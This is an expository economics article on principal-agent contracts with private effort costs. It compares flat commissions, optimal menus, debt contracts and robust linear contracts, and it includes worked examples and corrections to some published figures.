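Outcomes A and B are worth nothing to the principal, but B is evidence of effort. If the agent's cost is certain to be 1, she pays him 1 for outcome B. He takes action 2 and gets 0.5 on average, which just covers his effort. She keeps the other 0.5, and no contract can earn her more because this is the most welfare any action produces.

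Now suppose that with a small probability ε the agent's cost is 0. This agent can take action 3 for free and collect the payment of 1 almost every time. He creates about twice as much welfare as the other type but keeps nearly all of it, so the principal's average revenue falls to about 0.5(1 − ε). Offering him a separate contract would not help her, because he can always claim that his cost is 1.

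She has two ways of earning more from him, but neither is worthwhile if ε is small. She could shift some pay from outcome B to the valuable outcome, but she would then have to pay the ordinary agent more. Or she could pay nothing, which would earn her about 0.25 + 0.75ε, less than 0.5(1 − ε) when ε is below 0.2. Alon and colleagues prove only that revenue falls below 0.5, but the figure of 0.5(1 − ε) follows from their example as δ approaches zero.

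### How many contracts the menu needs

The best menu can also be very long, even with few outcomes. Another example from the sequel has n costly actions and only two outcomes besides zero. Action i takes i²/n units of effort and leads to the better outcome with probability i/n. Costs are uniformly distributed from 1 to a high maximum, and the best plan uses every action.

As costs rise, agents should switch from action i + 1 to action i at a particular cost. A contract makes them switch there only if the gap between its two payments is (D + 2i + 1)/2, where D is the difference between the two rewards. The required gap is different for each i, so a contract can work for at most two neighbouring actions, and the menu needs at least (n − 1)/2 contracts. If the principal could see the action, a single list of prices would be enough.

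A shorter menu might earn nearly as much in this example. In another example, by Castiglioni and colleagues, the principal loses most of her revenue if she can offer only one contract. Each type has a suitable action that produces two outcomes equally often: the reward, and a worthless outcome that identifies the type. With a menu, the principal can pay each type a bonus for his own identifying outcome. The bonus must be almost as large as the reward, so she makes a small profit on each type.

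A single contract would have to offer all the bonuses. But each type has a slightly costlier action that leads to the reward just as often and can produce all of the identifying outcomes. Under a single contract, the agent would take that action to collect the bonuses meant for other types as well, and the principal would lose money. She can therefore profit from only a few types, and the best menu earns at least n/24 times as much as the best single contract, where n is the number of actions. This shows that no constant bounds the ratio, which answers a question Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang asked in 2021. The ratio can grow at most in proportion to n, because the best commission always earns at least 1/n of what the best menu does.

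## When a flat commission is nearly as good as the best menu

A commission avoids most of the problems with the best menu. It is a single number, and its revenue depends only on each action's average reward and effort, so the principal doesn't need to know the exact odds of every outcome. But it earns less than the best menu. In the running example, the best commission is 40%. Type 1 then takes action 2, type 4 takes action 1, and the principal earns 9 on average. The best single contract earns 10 and the best menu earns 11, so half of the shortfall comes from giving up screening and half from making the contract linear.

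### A commission at its worst

The shortfall can be much larger. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, studied a principal who knows the agent's cost, and constructed problems in which every commission does badly. In Alon and colleagues' version, the cost is 1 per unit of effort. Action i always earns a reward of 1/δⁱ and takes 1/δⁱ − (i + 1) + iδ units of effort. With δ = 0.01, the first three actions are:

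| Action | Reward | Effort | Welfare | Commission needed | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 98.01 | 1.99 | 98.01% | 1.99 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 9,997.02 | 2.98 | 99.99% | 1 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 999,996.03 | 3.97 | 99.9999% | 1 |

Each further action multiplies the reward by 100 but adds only 0.99 to welfare. The agent will take the next action only if he gets almost all of the extra reward, and a commission gives him the same share of the whole reward. With ten actions, the principal could earn 10.9 by paying him exactly his cost for the largest reward and nothing for the others, while her best commission earns her 1.99.

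When the principal knows the agent's cost and there are n actions, the best contract can earn up to n times as much as the best commission. Dütting and colleagues also proved that this ratio grows at most logarithmically with the spread in average rewards, and likewise with the spread in costs. A commission can therefore do very badly only if there are many actions and both rewards and costs vary enormously. With ten actions, the rewards in the example run from 100 to 10²⁰.

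Even when costs are private, the best commission earns at least 1/n of the best menu's revenue, so the worst case is no worse than when costs are known. To prove this, Alon and colleagues split virtual welfare, an upper limit on any menu's revenue, into one part for each step from an action to the next. Suppose a step adds ΔR to the reward and Δγ to the effort, and agents with costs up to z take it in the plan with the highest virtual welfare. That step contributes G(z)(ΔR − zΔγ), which is what the principal would earn from it by paying each of these agents zΔγ.

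One of the n steps must contribute at least 1/n of the total. The principal can choose the commission α that makes αΔR equal to zΔγ for that step. The same agents then take that step for the same extra pay. She may earn little from the other steps, but she can't lose money on them, because she keeps a share 1 − α of every reward.

### Thin tails

The 1/n guarantee is weak when the number of actions, n, is large. Alon and colleagues' main result is a guarantee that does not depend on n. It requires that the lowest-cost types not produce most of the welfare, a condition they call a thin tail. A problem has a (κ, η)-thin tail if types with costs up to κ produce at most a share 1 − η of the total welfare when every agent takes the action that creates the most welfare given his cost.

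Theorem 1 turns this into a guarantee. Let c_q be the cost such that a share q of agents have costs of at most c_q. If the problem has a (c_q/α, η)-thin tail, a commission of α earns at least a (1 − α)ηq share of the total welfare, which is an approximation factor of 1/((1 − α)ηq). No menu can earn more than the total welfare, so the commission also earns at least that share of the best menu's revenue.

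The proof compares agents with different costs. Under a commission of α, an agent with cost αc gets αRᵢ − γᵢαc from action i. This is α times Rᵢ − γᵢc, the welfare that an agent with cost c would create by taking the same action. So the agent with cost αc chooses the action that maximizes welfare for type c. (With the more general cost function of the 2025 revision, he works at least that hard.) The principal keeps 1 − α of the reward, and the reward is never less than the welfare, so her profit from type αc is at least 1 − α times the most welfare that type c could create.

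Let κ = c_q/α, and let W be the most welfare that type κ could create. A share q of agents have costs of ακ or less, and the principal earns at least (1 − α)W from each of them. Types above κ can each create at most W, so together they add at most W to average welfare. If they account for at least a share η of average welfare, then W is at least η times average welfare, and the guarantee follows.

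Theorem 2 is more precise because it compares each type c above κ with type αc. This works well if agents with costs up to αc are not much rarer than agents with costs up to c. Alon and colleagues call a distribution slowly increasing if G(αc) ≥ βG(c) for every c above κ, and the guarantee is then (1 − α)βη of welfare.

Neither theorem implies that a commission does well with every type. It may earn very little from an agent with a cost of 1 and still do well overall, because revenue from agents with lower costs makes up for it. In an example from Alon and colleagues, the agent's cost is 1 with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. Some commission still earns at least ε/(4(2 − ε)) of welfare, which is 1/76 when ε is 10%, for any number of actions.

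This small change changes the result for the ten actions above. A 50% commission is enough to get an agent with a cost of one half to take action 10, which creates welfare of about half of 10²⁰. The principal still earns almost nothing from agents with a cost of 1, compared with the 10.9 she could make if they were the only type, but 10.9 is now a negligible part of the total.

### Guarantees for common distributions

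The guarantees improve for some common cost distributions. Suppose costs start at zero and higher costs are never more common than lower ones, as with uniform and exponential distributions. Then at least half of the agents with costs below c have costs below c/2. Theorem 2 applies with α = β = ½, and no welfare comes from types at or below zero, so η = 1. A 50% commission therefore earns at least a quarter of welfare.

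The same commission earns at least half of the best menu's revenue. Under a 50% commission, an agent maximises ½Rᵢ − γᵢc, which is the same as maximising Rᵢ − 2cγᵢ. For these distributions the virtual cost φ(c) is at least 2c, so the agent already works at least as hard as he would under the plan with the highest virtual welfare. The principal keeps half of the reward, which is at least half of that plan's virtual welfare.

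For a normal distribution cut off at zero, with a standard deviation at least 1.77 times the mean, virtual cost is at least 1.5 times the actual cost. A commission of two thirds then earns at least a third of the best revenue. If the lowest cost is above zero, the guarantee again depends on how much welfare the lowest-cost types produce. Some commission earns at least a ninth of welfare when higher costs are never more common than lower ones and types with costs up to three times the lowest produce no more than a third of welfare.

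When costs are uniformly distributed from zero, virtual cost is exactly 2c, so a 50% commission induces the plan with the highest virtual welfare. The commission is then the best of all menus if the highest-cost type does nothing under that plan. This condition is weaker than the one Alon and colleagues used in 2021, because it compares the reward with twice that type's cost of effort.

For example, suppose agents' costs per unit of effort are uniform between 0 and 10. Action 1 takes 1 unit of effort and yields an average reward of 10, and action 2 takes 3 units and yields 18. Under a 50% commission, agents with costs up to 2 take action 2, agents with costs between 2 and 5 take action 1, and the rest do nothing. The principal earns 0.2 · 9 + 0.3 · 5 = 3.3 on average. No menu can earn more, whatever outcome probabilities produce these average rewards.

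Total welfare in this example is 6.6, so the commission earns half of it. The guarantee for distributions of this shape is only a quarter, and Theorem 1 alone gives about 1/34. The 1/34 comes from setting α to one half, given that 14% of agents have costs below 1.42 and agents with costs above twice that level produce 41% of the welfare.

Alon and colleagues respond to the concern that constants like these are too weak to explain why firms pay commissions. They argue that welfare is a demanding benchmark, since even the best menu may earn much less, and that the constants matter mainly for comparing one setting with another. The worst-case loss grows with the number of actions when the principal knows the agent's cost, but not when the cost is uncertain and its distribution has a thin tail. This is a good reason to think that uncertainty about costs favours commissions, but a firm paying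 one might still be losing half its profit. It can estimate its own loss more precisely by comparing its maximum virtual welfare with what its best commission earns.

### Why spread-out costs are not enough

Alon and colleagues argue that spread-out costs are not enough to guarantee that a flat commission performs well, because low-cost types may produce nearly all the welfare even when most agents have much higher costs. In their main example, costs are uniform between 1 and 100, and an average reward of i takes ξi^λ units of effort, where ξ is positive and λ is greater than 1. If λ is close to 1, a slightly higher cost greatly reduces the best level of output. At λ = 1.01, types with costs between 1 and 2 produce more than 99.8% of the welfare. The researchers calculate that the best commission then earns at most 0.4% of welfare, compared with at least 18.5% when λ is 3 or more.

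These percentages are too low. Under a commission of α, every type produces α^(1/(λ−1)) of the welfare-maximising output. The best commission is therefore 1/λ, whereas the paper gives λ/(2λ − 1), and it earns λ^(−1/(λ−1)) of the maximum welfare. That is 37% at λ = 1.01 and 58% at λ = 3, and it never falls below 1/e (about 37%). So a commission can do reasonably well even with a very fat tail.

The argument for an example in the paper's appendix has a different gap. The example combines the actions from the known-cost problem with uniform costs starting at 1, and the argument assumes that agents create no welfare if action n isn't worthwhile for them. But with δ = 0.01, action 1 is still worthwhile for agents with costs up to about 1.02. These agents produce nearly all the welfare, and a commission of about 99% earns half of it.

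The conclusion is still correct, and the appendix example works if the rewards grow faster. Let costs be uniform between 1 and 100, and give each of ten actions its own outcome. Step i, from action i − 1 to action i, adds 100²ⁱ to the reward and takes 100²ⁱ/(1 + 100⁻ⁱ) units of extra effort. Each step then adds about the same amount to the best menu's revenue. A commission that is right for one step is too low for anyone to take the harder steps, and so high that the principal keeps almost nothing from the easier ones. The best menu therefore earns nearly ten times as much as the best commission. All of the welfare comes from agents with costs between 1 and 1.01, so the principal knows almost exactly the cost of every agent worth employing.

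### Other simple contracts

Thin tails do not make every simple contract nearly optimal. In a debt contract, the principal keeps each reward up to a fixed face value, and the agent gets anything above it. Alon and colleagues show that even when the tail is thin, the best debt contract can earn the principal less than the best contract overall by a factor proportional to n.

In their example, effort costs almost nothing, and every action usually earns a reward of 1. With ten actions and one choice of the example's parameter, action 10 also has a 10% chance of a reward of 100, and action 9 has a 0.09% chance of a reward of 10,000. Action 10 has the higher average reward, about 10.9 compared with 10. But under a debt contract with a high face value, the agent gives up most of a reward of 100 and little of a reward of 10,000, so he prefers action 9. To get him to take action 10, the principal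 must lower the face value to about 10, and she then keeps only about 1.9 on average. No debt contract earns her much more than 2, while a tiny commission gets the agent to take action 10 and leaves her nearly all of the 10.9.

Contracts that pay for only one outcome can fail just as badly. Suppose the best action almost always yields a reward of 1, but spreads its successes evenly over a large number n of outcomes. Each other action reaches one of these outcomes about twice as often as the best action does, and otherwise yields nothing. Whichever outcome the principal pays for, the agent does better with the action that reaches it more often. The principal can therefore earn at most 2/n, compared with one half from a 50% commission.

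These examples seem to conflict with *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2022), which gives conditions under which the best menu is a single debt contract. The central condition, multiplicative separability, requires that any change of effort by any type shift the odds of the outcomes in the same direction, though by different amounts. All types then agree on which contract rewards effort most strongly. If the principal offers only that one, agents work at least as efficiently as before, and they can no longer pick whichever contract pays most for the effort they intend to make. This contract is a debt contract if better outcomes become relatively more likely as effort rises and the principal's payoff is not allowed to fall when the outcome improves.

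The condition always holds when there are only two outcomes, but it fails in Alon and colleagues' model, where doing nothing leads to an outcome that no other action produces. In the running example, moving from action 1 to 2 or from 2 to 3 shifts probability from a reward of 10 to a reward of 30, while moving from action 0 to 1 shifts it from a reward of 0 to a reward of 10. The types can therefore disagree about which contract is strongest, which leaves room for screening.

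### Types with more than one number

The guarantees also depend on the types differing only in their cost of effort. In *Bayesian Agency*, Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2021) let both the costs and the odds of each outcome vary with the type, and showed that commissions can then do badly even if the agent only chooses between working and not working.

In their example, type k can produce only outcome k, which is worth 2⁻ᵏ and costs him 2⁻ᵏ(1 − 2⁻ᵏ). Each type is four times as common as the one before. The principal can pay for each outcome exactly what it costs to produce, and she then earns the same total profit from every type. Type k will work for a commission only if it is at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, so hiring the later types means giving up nearly all the profit on the earlier ones. Whatever commission she chooses, she earns at most twice what she could have made from a single type. With 100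 types, the best contract therefore earns at least 50 times as much as the best commission.

Rewards in this example shrink exponentially, and the loss is small in absolute terms. When all rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, some commission earns at least 1/ρ of the best revenue, minus 2^(1 − ρ/2), for any ρ of 2 or more. At ρ = 50, the subtracted term is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. Castiglioni and colleagues proved in 2021 that the earlier hardness result for single contracts also holds for these richer types, so a principal with limited computing power can't count on doing much better than a commission in the worst case.

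### Defending commissions without probabilities

Economists more often defend commissions with worst-case arguments. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom suggested in 1987 that linear pay is popular because it is robust, and Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, made this idea precise. In his model, the principal knows some of the agent's possible actions but suspects there are others, and she judges each contract by the least it could earn her. The best contract by this standard is linear.

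In the running example, suppose the agent is known to be type 1 and gets a 40% commission. Action 2 gives him 5 after costs, so any unknown action he prefers must pay him at least 5 on average. The principal's 60% is then worth at least 7.5. The menu's contract for type 1 pays him 14 for a reward of 30 and nothing otherwise, which gives him 4 after costs. If he also has a free action that earns 30 with probability slightly above 2/7 and nothing otherwise, he would prefer it, and the principal would earn only about 4.6 instead of the 16 she expected.

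Dütting and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2018 for a principal who knows every action's cost and average reward but not the probability of each outcome. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) extends this kind of result to agents who divide their effort among several tasks.

In Alon and colleagues' defence, the principal needs a distribution of types to choose the right commission, but she need not assume the worst about unknown actions. She can, however, estimate a good commission from data. Høgsgaard (2026) proves in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts* that she can pick the commission that would have earned the most from a sample of agents, and that no other method needs a substantially smaller sample.

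### How much screening can add

Every agent faces the same commission, so any guarantee for commissions also limits how much a principal can gain by screening agents by type. If a commission earns at least half as much as the best menu, screening can at most double her income. In the uniform example with a revenue of 3.3, screening gains her nothing.

The worst-case approach gives a stronger result about screening. In *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) let Carroll's principal choose a contract at random before showing it to the agent. This can raise her guaranteed revenue by an arbitrarily large factor, and she only needs to randomize over commissions. Menus cannot raise the guarantee further, even though the agent knows which actions he can take and she doesn't.
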